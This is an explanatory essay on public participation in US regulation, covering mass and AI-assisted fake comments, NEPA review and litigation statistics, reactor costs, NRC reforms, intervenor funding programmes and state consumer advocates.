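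The Administrative Procedure Act does not tell agencies to count comments as votes, and there is little sign that they do. Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised 62.3% of requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. If officials had simply been following the majority, opposition should have produced more revisions than support. (Some requirements had both, so the test is a rough one.)

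Marcum and Paine, who both used to read comments as federal officials, worry that a huge number of comments can hide the few that contain something new. The reported total can also be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone submitting a file on regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site would add that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the real figure was about 164,000.

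A campaign may still help its organisers outside the rulemaking, for instance by showing members of Congress that voters care. Comparing the proposed and final texts would not show this benefit.

### Fake and machine-written comments

The best-known case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received about 25 million comments, many of them from mass campaigns, according to Spangher and colleagues. Marcum and Paine attribute the volume largely to a bot-farm scheme. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes comments sent under stolen identities and bots that used the names of dead people.

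It is unclear whether the fake comments changed the result. The commission's reply cited individual comments, which was unusual and suggests that it relied more on particular letters than on the total number. But anyone who sent an honest short letter was less likely to be noticed.

In Britain, officials found and removed most of the fakes in a 2023 consultation on vaping. In *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, Black (2026) quotes a newspaper's account of a University of Edinburgh study of the 118,756 responses. The health department judged 76% of them fraudulent, and almost all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If the department had counted every response, it would have seen a large majority against its plan.

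These bots mostly ticked boxes on a form. Language models can now write a different letter for every name, which makes the fakes harder to spot. A 2025 fight over gas heating near Los Angeles may be an early example. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The district's board normally gets only a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing advocacy letters. In June the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

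The district's security staff had contacted a small sample of the senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. Government Technology ran the Los Angeles Times account of the case under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which is more definite than the evidence allows. Nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were fake. The consultant behind the campaign said CiviClick had made it easy for real residents to write to the board.

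Board members had other reasons to vote no. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, many residents worried about the cost, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Even so, people inside the agency thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board, and the outcome would have changed if two members had voted differently. Such influence is more plausible on a local board that includes elected politicians than at a federal agency whose staff must justify a rule in writing. A politician may reasonably care how many constituents are angry, even if none of them has said anything new.

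Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that environmental groups have asked state and local officials to investigate suspected fake comments on the rules. One of the groups, California Environmental Voters, says in its appeal, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, that constituents in North Carolina denied sending messages about gas projects that officials had received in their names. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several American communities have received seemingly fake messages against renewable energy.

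People can also use language models honestly, to help write their own comments. Spangher and colleagues had several models comment on 558 real proposals. Only 18–30% of the models' points matched one that a real commenter had made, and the models' comments requested small modifications much more often than people's did. About 5% of GPT-5-mini's points opposed the proposal, compared with 30% of people's, and almost none argued from experience. A fishing club member who asked one of these models for a letter about warm water might get several polite paragraphs on monitoring procedures and nothing about the dead bass, which the agency may not have heard about from anyone else. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

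## What environmental review and hearings change, and what they cost in time

An agency that writes an environmental impact statement takes public comments on it, much as it does on a rule. But NEPA controls only how the agency studies a project. If the agency finds that a reactor's warm water will kill most of the bass in a river, it can publish that finding, explain why the electricity is worth more, and still approve the reactor, though another law, such as the Clean Water Act, may forbid it. NEPA's defenders and critics both cite statistics, most of them correct. Defenders think agencies and companies choose better projects when they have to look at the harm first and publish what they find. Critics think the main result is years of paperwork and lawsuits.

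### From categorical exclusion to impact statement

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) describes three levels of review. The lightest is a categorical exclusion. An agency lists the kinds of action that normally do no significant harm, and anything on the list can go ahead without a study unless there are "extraordinary circumstances". Replacing the roof of a ranger station might qualify, unless rare bats live in it. The Department of Energy can process an exclusion in a day or two, though the Forest Service has reported an average of 177 days.

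For a project that isn't on the list, the agency may write an environmental assessment, a shorter study of whether the effects would be significant. If they wouldn't be, the agency publishes a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. The agency can also reach that finding by requiring mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the harm. Suppose a power company wants a larger water intake that would suck in young fish. A fine screen might reduce the losses enough to avoid a full statement. The company has good reason to offer the screen, because the statement could take another two years.

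A project with significant effects needs the full statement. The agency announces that it is starting one and asks the public what it should cover. It then publishes a draft that compares the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing. For the reactor upstream of the fishing club, the other alternatives might include cooling towers or a different site. The agency takes comments, revises the draft where necessary, publishes the final statement and announces its choice in a record of decision. Opponents can sue over the final decision but not over the draft.

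### How long a statement takes

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, oversees NEPA across the government. CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final statements. The median time from first notice to final statement fell from 3.5 years for statements finished in 2013–16 to 2.4 years for those finished in 2021–24, and was 2.2 years in 2024 alone.

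A few environmental impact statements take far longer than most, including 15 that took 13 to 14 years, and these raise the average. For 2021–24, the median time to the record of decision was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8, so different estimates of how long a review takes may describe the same projects.

Neither figure shows how much time NEPA adds. The count starts at the first notice, so it leaves out any earlier work by the agency. It also includes any pauses when the developer changes the design or runs out of money, and CEQ did not try to identify what caused them. A utility would have spent some of those years on engineering and finance anyway.

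The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends NEPA, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data showing that NEPA played a significant part in delays, but such limited data doesn't show that NEPA's part was small.

### One lawsuit in 450 reviews, or one in two

Ruple and Race estimated that opponents went to court over only one NEPA decision in 450 between 2001 and 2013. Agencies produced about 500 draft and final statements a year, which government auditors put at about 1% of all reviews. That implies roughly 51,800 reviews a year, nearly all of them exclusions. Over the same 13 years there were 1,499 court cases, or about 115 a year:

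- 51,800 ÷ 115 = 450

The total is a rough estimate because nobody keeps a government-wide count of exclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours faster permitting, accepts the data but rejects the conclusion that lawsuits are a small burden. Hardly anyone would sue over work on a ranger station's roof, so thousands of such projects are little help in estimating the risk of a lawsuit over a power line.

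Large projects look very different. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* tracks wind, solar and geothermal projects that completed NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. It also reports figures from Bennon and Wilson, who studied large energy and transport projects with environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and mid-2018.

A rough figure for all impact statements falls between these extremes. *The Procedural Hangover*, a report from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to make building easier, found that 37% of district court rulings on NEPA concerned impact statements. Applying that share to 115 cases a year gives about 43 cases, compared with an average of 241 final statements.

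| Out of every 100 | How many ended up in court |
|---|---|
| NEPA reviews of all kinds, 2001–13 | 0.2 |
| Final impact statements (rough estimate) | 18 |
| Solar projects with a statement, 2009–23 | 38 (12 of 32) |
| Wind projects with a statement, 2009–23 | 50 (8 of 16) |
| Solar projects with a statement, 2010–18 (Bennon and Wilson) | 64 |
| Wind projects with a statement, 2010–18 (Bennon and Wilson) | 38 |

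NEPA does not overwhelm the courts with lawsuits, but a bank lending to a wind farm should still expect one. The two solar figures differ partly because of timing. In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management hurried a group of projects through review so they could qualify for stimulus money. Opponents challenged 10 of the solar projects and three of the wind projects in court, arguing that the bureau had rushed the studies and not consulted tribes properly. Suits against the bureau's reviews almost stopped after 2014, so the early suits carry more weight in a study that ends in 2018.

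Ruple and Race noticed a similar pattern across agencies. The Forest Service finishes its statements faster than most agencies and is sued about 40% more often than expected from its share of statements. The Federal Highway Administration takes an average of 7.3 years and is sued about a third as often as expected. The relationship was not statistically significant. Careful studies may prevent lawsuits, or logging may make people angrier than road widening does.

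### Who wins, and how much time they lose

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review was published. The institute concluded that NEPA suits overwhelmingly work as a form of delay. Its follow-up covered more than 1,400 cases in district and appeals courts. Courts found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it in 26% of rulings, and the median project spent a year and seven months in court.

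Eric Biber, a law professor, objects in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that win rates are weak evidence of whether suits have merit. Agencies may settle the cases they expect to lose and let the courts decide the ones they expect to win. Biber also notes that both reports cover only projects that somebody sued over. According to figures that Ruple and Race cite, environmental groups won 35% of their NEPA cases in district courts, while other plaintiffs won 16%. That seems inconsistent with the idea that environmental groups will file any suit, whatever its merit, to cause delay.

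Developers can also often keep building during a lawsuit, so the 4.2 years are not all lost time. Opponents challenged 12 solar projects with impact statements in court, and four of these were running before the appeals courts ruled. Resources for the Future found that wind and solar projects took about as long to develop whether or not anyone sued, though its sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. But lawsuits ended or helped end three renewable projects, and six more had long delays while their developers waited for appeals.

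The Breakthrough Institute's main example is the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of a California forest. An environmental group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge agreed that the Forest Service had not studied the owl properly and stopped the work. The service supplied more information, and the judge lifted the order in March 2018. The group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole project area, presumably including much of the owl's habitat there.

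This is a strong example of the harm delay can do, but the court order lasted only 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire. The Forest Service may have held off on thinning because of the appeal. The Breakthrough Institute admits that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have helped.

### Projects that changed after review

Lawsuits over environmental review are easier to count than the projects it improved. The Center for American Progress describes five infrastructure projects as successes of NEPA, but concedes that showing that a review prevented a bad result means "proving a negative". Agencies rarely record which parts of a design came from the review and which the engineers would have chosen anyway. Advocates also chose the five examples, much as the Breakthrough Institute chose Smokey.

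In one of the clearer cases, the Quechan Tribe won a temporary order stopping the Imperial Valley solar project on federal land in California. The developers sold the project early in 2011, and the new owner moved it to nearby farmland, avoiding the dispute over the original site. The timing suggests that the lawsuit caused the move, although the developers may also have had financial reasons to sell.

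Other changes happen out of court. National environmental groups negotiated agreements over some of the early solar projects in California and then supported them. Resources for the Future suggests that developers learned from the first lawsuits to avoid sensitive places and talk to tribes sooner, which could explain why the lawsuits almost stopped. But the bureau completed only seven wind and solar impact statements between early 2014 and the end of 2023, so there was also much less to sue over.

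Mitigation may be NEPA's largest benefit and the hardest to measure. If a power company adds a fish screen to avoid a full environmental impact statement, the file contains only a short assessment and no record of a dispute. Agencies published 216 final impact statements in 2001 and 181 in 2013. Ruple and Race thought more mitigation might be one reason for the decline, but they could not test this, and the annual total had risen to 305 in between.

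Biber recommends following every proposed project of an important kind, such as power lines, and recording which reviews and lawsuits each one faces. This would provide a sensible denominator for calculating how often projects face them, but it would miss projects that nobody proposed for fear of a lawsuit.

### Why reactors became so expensive

American reactors became much more expensive in the same years that NEPA and contested hearings gave opponents more ways to fight them, but four well-known studies of reactor costs point mostly to other causes.

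In 1981 the energy analyst Charles Komanoff published a comparison of 46 reactors completed in the 1970s. He found that the cost per kilowatt of capacity, excluding inflation and interest, had risen by about 142% between 1971 and 1978. He thought regulators had demanded more of each reactor as the number of reactors grew, to keep the total risk of an accident from growing too. That is plausible, but many other things also grew steadily in the 1970s, and he could not easily separate their effects statistically.

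In 2007, Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculated the cost of electricity from 99 American reactors. The results varied widely, largely because construction costs did. The figures include interest during construction, so any delay raises them, regardless of what caused it.

In 2016 Jessica Lovering and two colleagues compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, while South Korea's fell as it built similar reactors repeatedly. The study used the "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder finished it in one night and paid no interest. Interest on an idle plant therefore cannot explain the American increase. Koomey and Hultman later criticised the study for leaving out interest, and doubted the Korean figures because nobody independent had checked them.

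Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke the costs down further in 2020. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor equipment. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. On recent projects, labour productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

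A hearing before construction is cheap by comparison. Cohen linked disputes over accident safety to 11 extra months, which would cost a utility that had spent only $40 million about $3 million in interest. A new safety rule in the middle of construction can cost far more, because workers may have to tear out pipes they have just installed. Faulty work has the same effect, as it did at Shoreham.

These causes are hard to separate completely. A plant that starts a year late is more likely to face a new safety rule before it is finished. Critics also helped bring about some of the rules, including the core cooling standards. Anyone who counts those rules against public participation should also count the extra safety in its favor, which none of the four studies measures.

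### Seven County

The Supreme Court made NEPA suits harder to win in May 2025. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit had cancelled the railway's approval because the federal railway board had not adequately studied the drilling and refining the line would encourage. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the justices reversed that ruling 8–0, though three wrote separately.

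Justice Kavanaugh's opinion held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. Courts must also give agencies "substantial deference" on how much to study and in what detail. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a judge can sometimes leave an approval in force while the agency fixes an inadequate statement. This may matter most to opponents, because a suit that leaves the permit in force causes much less delay.

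Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, changed it or announced a new one. Even before this case, the Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger, according to the Cato Institute's essay *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The change mainly affects the lower courts, which had been more willing to rule for challengers. The Breakthrough Institute's figure of 26% therefore probably overstates an opponent's chances now.

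### The Council's rules and the NRC's proposal

Each agency also now writes its own NEPA procedures. CEQ had issued NEPA regulations for the whole government since 1978, but in late 2024 and early 2025 two courts concluded that it had no power to make binding rules, and President Trump ordered a change of policy. *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) reports that the CEQ regulations ended on 11 April 2025.

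Congress has also changed the statute. A 2023 law set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, and a 2025 law lets developers pay a fee for a faster review. Broader bills have had more trouble passing. A Senate compromise failed at the end of 2024. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would give opponents 150 days to sue and limit judges' power to cancel permits, but the Senate did not quickly pass it. Any bill that has not passed both houses when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

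The NRC has moved faster. In April 2026 it finished new categorical exclusions and its generic study for new reactors. In July it proposed to limit its environmental reviews to effects it has the power to regulate, generally radiation and security. The NRC would no longer study dust, noise or warm water, and intervenors could not file contentions about them. This would roughly restore the AEC's position on warm water before *Calvert Cliffs*.

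The proposal would also end draft impact statements, so the public would comment only at the start. In most cases the NRC would compare licensing a reactor with only one alternative, not licensing it. The agency reasons that it cannot choose a utility's site or technology, so studying other choices would not affect its decision. Construction permits and licence renewals could qualify for categorical exclusions. The fishing club could still fight the warm water under the Clean Water Act, but only before another agency.

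Comments closed on 21 August. Kriha and colleagues, who advise developers, expect lawsuits if the NRC adopts the proposal as written.

### Accidents at ageing reactors

The D.C. Circuit's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the July ruling on licence renewals, shows how much discretion *Seven County* gives an agency. The NRC has already renewed the original 40-year licences of most American reactors, usually for 20 years at a time. Its generic study for renewals settles 59 of 80 environmental issues, including severe accidents, in which the reactor core is badly damaged. The NRC rated the impact of these accidents "small" because it multiplies the harm by the probability, and it considers them extremely unlikely.

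Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club argued that the NRC had neglected two things that make accidents more likely, namely old components and a changing climate. Its own staff had identified gaps in their knowledge of ageing in 2014. The NRC replied that its maintenance and inspection rules keep failure rates roughly constant. It also had a large margin. In 1996 it had estimated an upper limit for the risk and called even that small, and its newer estimates were on average about 120 times lower. (The NRC described this as a decrease of more than 10,000%, but nothing can decrease by more than 100%.)

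The judges accepted this. Ageing and storms would have to raise the risk more than a hundredfold to change the result, and nobody had suggested that they would. In *New York v. NRC* in 2012, the same court had refused to let the agency rely on its inspections to show that fuel pools would not leak. This time the NRC had studied the accidents themselves and used the inspections only to support one assumption. Following *Seven County*, the court deferred to the agency on how closely to examine the rest.

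I find the margin persuasive for the typical reactor, but it is an average, and an old plant on a river that floods could have a much smaller one. Beyond Nuclear complained in *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* that the judges had asked whether the review was "reasonably explained" instead of evaluating the real risks. That is true, but NEPA doesn't let judges do much more.

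The court said opponents of a particular renewal still have ways to raise the issue, because a plant's owner must disclose significant new information and the NRC can grant a waiver. To get a waiver, the fishing club would need a sworn statement explaining what is special about the plant, and it would probably have to hire the hydrologist again to produce one.

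## Who pays for outside expertise: intervenor funding and public advocates

According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976), a complicated federal proceeding could cost an outside group over $100,000 for lawyers and another $40,000 or $50,000 for expert witnesses. The total is more than $800,000 in today's money. A utility can usually recover such expenses from its customers, so if the fishing club's members buy their electricity from the company they are opposing, they pay for its experts as well as their own hydrologist.

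Governments have tried paying outsiders to take part and have set up permanent public offices to argue for customers. Federal agencies experimented with payments in the 1970s and mostly abandoned them. The states have done more of both, nearly always in disputes about the price of electricity, gas, water or telephone service.

### The Federal Trade Commission's programme

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices. In 1972 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, told the FTC that it could pay some expenses of participants who had no money. The FTC did not start a programme, but Congress gave it explicit authority to make such payments in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, and $1 million to spend. According to the law professor Boyer's *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings*, the agency had neither asked for this power nor expected it.

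The FTC paid for a group's lawyers and experts only if the group represented an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation and that the FTC needed to hear from to write a fair rule. The group also had to be unable to pay its own way. The hearing officer compared the group's financial stake with the cost of taking part, so a trade association with millions of dollars at risk would normally not have qualified.

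*Kept Critics* (1981), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says the FTC had by then paid nearly $2 million to outsiders to comment on its proposals. It cites testimony to Congress that supporters of more regulation received 95% of the money between November 1978 and May 1979. Some imbalance was inevitable, because most businesses that opposed the rules could afford their own lawyers. But an agency that chooses which commenters to fund, as the FTC did, may favour groups that agree with it, and groups that need the money have a reason to keep agreeing.

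Boyer attributed much of the criticism to the FTC's limited resources and to a conflict between the programme's "technocratic" and "democratic" aims. To get better evidence, the FTC should pay whoever has the best economist, but to give unrepresented people a voice, it should pay people who may have no economist. Boyer concluded that nobody could judge the programme's success until Congress said which aim mattered more.

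By 1979, the Federal Trade Commission's payments to intervenors had become part of a bitter fight over the agency's powers. Critics in business and Congress called the payments an expensive, one-sided subsidy. Congress amended the funding provision in 1980 and repealed it in 1994.

### Greene County and the NRC

Most agencies had no statute like the FTC's, and for years it was unclear whether they could pay outsiders without one. The main test was a dispute over a high-voltage power line in Greene County, New York. The county's planning board and other opponents asked the Federal Power Commission to cover their costs or make the line's builder do so. An appeals court refused to order this in 1972. In January 1976 the Power Commission turned the opponents down again, saying they were "protecting their own interests". The next month the Comptroller General decided that the NRC could pay needy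 intervenors from its ordinary budget, and in May he extended the opinion to nine other agencies, including the Power Commission. The opponents relied on his opinion when they went back to court.

In the Second Circuit's *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1977), five of the eight judges sided with the commission, holding that only Congress could authorise payments to the opponents. Chief Judge Kaufman, one of the five, nevertheless agreed with the three dissenters that effective public participation required a reliable source of money, so half the court favoured public funding. The Justice Department told other agencies that the ruling did not bind them, and in 1978 the Agriculture Department won a case over its own payments.

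The AEC had tentatively decided in 1974 that it could pay intervenors, but in November 1976 the NRC declined to do so. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977) explains that the Comptroller General had worded his test for such payments in two ways. The looser wording allowed the NRC to pay an intervenor whom it needed for an adequate presentation of opposing views, while the stricter one allowed payment only if the NRC could not decide the case without that intervenor. The NRC chose the stricter wording and said it could not imagine such a case.

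The NRC also advised Congress against a general programme of intervenor funding, which it expected to delay licensing and cost perhaps several million dollars. It doubted that funded intervenors would add much, because it considered reactor safety well advanced and its own staff diligent. The accident at Three Mile Island happened 28 months later. The NRC was clearly too confident, though a funded intervenor might not have prevented the accident. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, who dissented, said that outsiders had often pushed the agency into necessary action and raised questions it would otherwise have missed.

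The NRC made one exception when it asked Congress for $200,000 to fund outsiders in a rulemaking on plutonium fuel, because the questions were unusually broad and new. This is a sensible principle, since outside experts are probably most useful where the regulator has least experience. Congress later used the laws that fund the NRC to ban it from paying intervenors.

Elsewhere the sums were small. By August 1978 the Energy Department had approved $127,865 for intervenors in three cases, according to a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO 1978). By 1981, four agencies had explicit authority to pay participants and three others ran programmes without explicit authority, according to GAO's *Review of Programs for Reimbursement for Public Participation in Federal Rulemaking Proceedings* (1981). Congress had told several other agencies to end their programmes or not to start them.

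### What remains at the federal level

Under the Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980, an individual, small business or nonprofit that wins against a federal agency can recover its legal and expert costs. The exception is when the agency's position was "substantially justified", meaning that a reasonable person could have defended it. The Act does not cover agency hearings on whether to grant or renew a licence, so the fishing club could not use it to pay for an NRC hearing, even if its flood contention succeeded. If the club later sued the NRC and won, it could recover the costs of the lawsuit, usually at a capped hourly rate.

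The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which replaced the Power Commission, has had authority to pay intervenors since 1978. The same law provided for an office of public participation, but FERC did not open one until 2021, after Congress pressed it to. In testimony published by FERC (2021), one witness recalled that the movement to fund consumers had faded as quickly as it began. A year later the Center for Progressive Reform was still proposing how FERC might design the payments, with no caps on costs and priority for marginalised communities.

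### How California pays intervenors

California has run an intervenor funding programme since the 1980s. It grew out of a dispute that reached the state supreme court in the late 1970s, over whether the state's utilities commission could compensate a consumer group without a specific law (California Public Utilities Commission (1998)). The legislature then passed such a law, which under the California Code covers all formal proceedings on electricity, gas, water and telephones.

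Suppose a tenants' group wants to oppose an electricity company's request for higher rates.

1. Early in the case, the group files a notice that it intends to claim compensation, with a plan of its work and a budget. It must show that paying for the work itself would be a significant financial hardship. A group can do this by showing that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part. If the increase is $5 a month, no tenant would sensibly spend $50,000 fighting it.

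2. The group hires its lawyers and experts and pays them out of its own funds while the case goes on.

3. After the final decision, it files a claim listing the hours worked, the rates charged and the parts of the decision that it influenced.

4. The commission decides whether the group made a "substantial contribution". The group need not win the case, but the commission must have adopted at least part of one of its factual, legal or policy arguments.

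5. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers, so millions of households each pay a tiny share.

The California Public Utilities Commission awarded $25.5 million from 2008 through 2012, or about $5.1 million a year and 14 cents a year for each Californian, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission*. Individual awards vary a good deal. In June 2026 the commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to Protect Our Communities Foundation* (2026) allowed $169,290 of the $182,820.75 that the group had claimed. In September its *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute* (2026) allowed $105,599.80, about half of the $212,935 that the institute had claimed 32 months earlier.

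Waiting for reimbursement is hard on small groups. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* calls having to pay costs upfront a major barrier for community organisations and tribes, and reports that several states are moving towards paying some or all of the compensation in advance.

The California State Auditor (2013) found that the awards had generally followed the law, but criticised how the commission administered them. The commission had not always ruled on eligibility within the required 30 days, so a group could do a lot of work before learning that it would not be paid. It also had no formal procedure for checking qualifications. In the audit's example, quoted by the San Diego Reader, the commission discovered in 2011 that the director of a local consumer group was not an active member of the State Bar. By September 2013 the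 commission had written a procedure for issuing eligibility rulings on time, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses* (2013).

Courts have also limited what counts as a contribution. Several groups opposed a merger between AT&T and T-Mobile, which the companies abandoned before the commission could rule on it. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018), the California Court of Appeal cancelled the groups' compensation. The court said that helping with an interim or procedural order could justify some payment, but not, by itself, "awarding every penny" claimed for the whole case.

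The substantial-contribution test keeps customers from paying for useless work. It also gives groups a reason to ask for things the commission might accept. A tenants' group that proposes a slightly lower rate has a fair chance of getting its money back, while one that argues, even correctly, against building a power station at all may get nothing.

### Paying in advance in Canada

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses that country's reactors, has had a funding programme for hearing participants since 2011. Nuclear companies pay for it through their fees. People apply before a hearing, and a committee separate from the regulator's staff reviews the applications, which partly reduces the concern that an agency will choose its own critics. Because the funding doesn't depend on the outcome, a group near an old reactor can hire a metallurgist before the hearing.

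Funding intervenors does not guarantee balanced representation. The Ontario Energy Board, which sets electricity and gas rates, can order utilities to pay intervenors' costs. Even so, Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* (2016) found that organisations of large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation before the board.

### How the states got consumer advocates

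A state utility commission decides what a monopoly electricity company may charge. In a rate case, the company asks for an increase, and the commission decides which costs customers must cover and how much profit shareholders may earn. It sets this profit as a return on equity, a percentage of the shareholders' investment.

Fuel prices rose steeply in the 1970s. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) report in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that by 1980 electric utilities were asking for about $11 billion in rate increases, more than ten times the 1970 figure. Factories could send lawyers to rate cases, but households mostly could not, and many people suspected that the regulatory commissions had come to serve the utilities. State legislatures responded by creating consumer advocates, public offices funded to represent utility customers before regulators.

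Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states that created a consumer advocate's office by statute, 30 of them in the 1970s and 1980s. NARUC, the association of state utility commissioners, counts 44 states and the District of Columbia, including those where the advocate is a nonprofit organisation or a division of the attorney general's office. In the 33 states, the governor appoints the advocate in 15, the attorney general in seven, and somebody else, such as a legislative committee, in 11. The average office had 10 to 15 staff in 2009 and a budget of $1–2 million. The money usually comes from the state budget or a charge on utilities.

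An advocate has no vote on the commission, but it can join any rate case without asking permission, see the company's filings, call witnesses and appeal. When Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois for an extra $337 million a year in 2006, it wanted a return on equity of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, which the legislature had created in 1983, hired an expert who used a different method and arrived at a much lower figure. The commission did not accept that figure, but the 10.045% it allowed was below the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

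### Do advocates make a difference?

In *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, Gormley (1983) compared these offices with grassroots citizens' groups, using data from 51 commissions and interviews with 284 advocates, executives and regulators in 12 states. Citizens' groups were effective on technically simple issues, while official advocates were effective when consumers agreed with one another.

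A dispute over whether a company may cut off a family's heating in January is easy to explain at a public meeting. The right return on equity is harder to explain, but nearly every customer would like a lower one, so that issue suits an official advocate's office with an economist. Official advocates have more trouble when one customer's gain is another's loss. Katz and Schneider (2023) describe advocates caught between households that want more support for equipment such as rooftop solar panels and households that cannot afford such equipment.

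Fremeth and his colleagues tried to measure the offices' effect on 1,349 rate reviews, covering 186 utilities from 1980 to 2007. Their estimates for an average utility are:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having an advocate |
|---|---|
| Chance of a rate review in a given year | 14 percentage points lower |
| Allowed return on equity | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Utility's operating income | $7.9 million a year lower (3.7%) |
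| Household's bill, from the lower return | $6.12 a year lower |
| Household's bill, from moving costs to businesses | $42 a year lower |

The cut of 0.45 points is small compared with the average allowed return of 13.5%, but even one utility's $7.9 million is several times what a typical advocate's office costs to run. The office is good value for customers, but the state as a whole doesn't gain, because shareholders lose what customers save. Earlier work by Holburn and Spiller found a reduction of 0.19 to 0.37 points in the 1980s.

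States that create advocates may be friendlier to consumers anyway. To allow for this, Fremeth and colleagues compared each state with itself over time, so the estimate for returns depends mainly on the 17 states that created an office in 1980 or later. A statistical method meant to remove other differences between states gave a larger effect, 0.83 points. The direction of the result seems fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. The $42 figure is much less reliable, as the researchers warn, because only three states created an advocate during the years it covers.

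### Why legislatures create them

Politicians had their own reasons for wanting these offices. Holburn and Vanden Bergh studied 46 states from 1970 to 1995, 31 of which created an advocate. A typical state without an advocate had a 2.6% chance of creating one in a given year, or 10.9% if Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

Democratic governments were also more likely to create an advocate's office when their hold on power was weak. The researchers estimated the chance at about 20% for the least secure governments and below 1% for the most secure. A party that expects to lose power may want to leave behind an office that will represent its voters, while one that expects to stay can act through the utility commission itself. The pattern held for advocates who represented households but not for those who also represented factories, presumably because factories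 could defend their own interests.

### Data centres in the rate cases of 2025 and 2026

The largest new customers for electricity are data centres, many of them built for AI. A utility may need new power stations and lines to serve one. If the data centre then closes early or uses less power than its owner promised, the utility's other customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists ways to prevent this, including contributions to construction costs, exit fees and special tariffs (official lists of a utility's prices and conditions).

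One of these cases began in Michigan on 7 February 2025, when Consumers Energy asked the state commission to approve, without a hearing, new conditions for data centres that would use 100 megawatts or more. Several parties objected, and the commission opened a contested case on a fast schedule, according to The National Law Review.

The state's attorney general, who often speaks for customers in such cases, asked the company for information and on 23 May asked the judge to make it answer. A coalition of environmental and consumer groups supported the request, and the judge heard arguments a week later, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's order. The judge had excluded the question of whether the company should serve data centres at all. No party disputed that it should, and the commission had no power to release the company from its duty to serve them.

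The commission approved the tariff with changes. A second coalition, which included the Union of Concerned Scientists, had proposed that the company explain in a separate filing how it would supply each very large new customer. The commission agreed, according to the Environmental Law & Policy Center, a member of that coalition. The commission also told the company to model a separate class of rates for these customers, but put off deciding how to divide the costs because it wanted the basic protections in place quickly.

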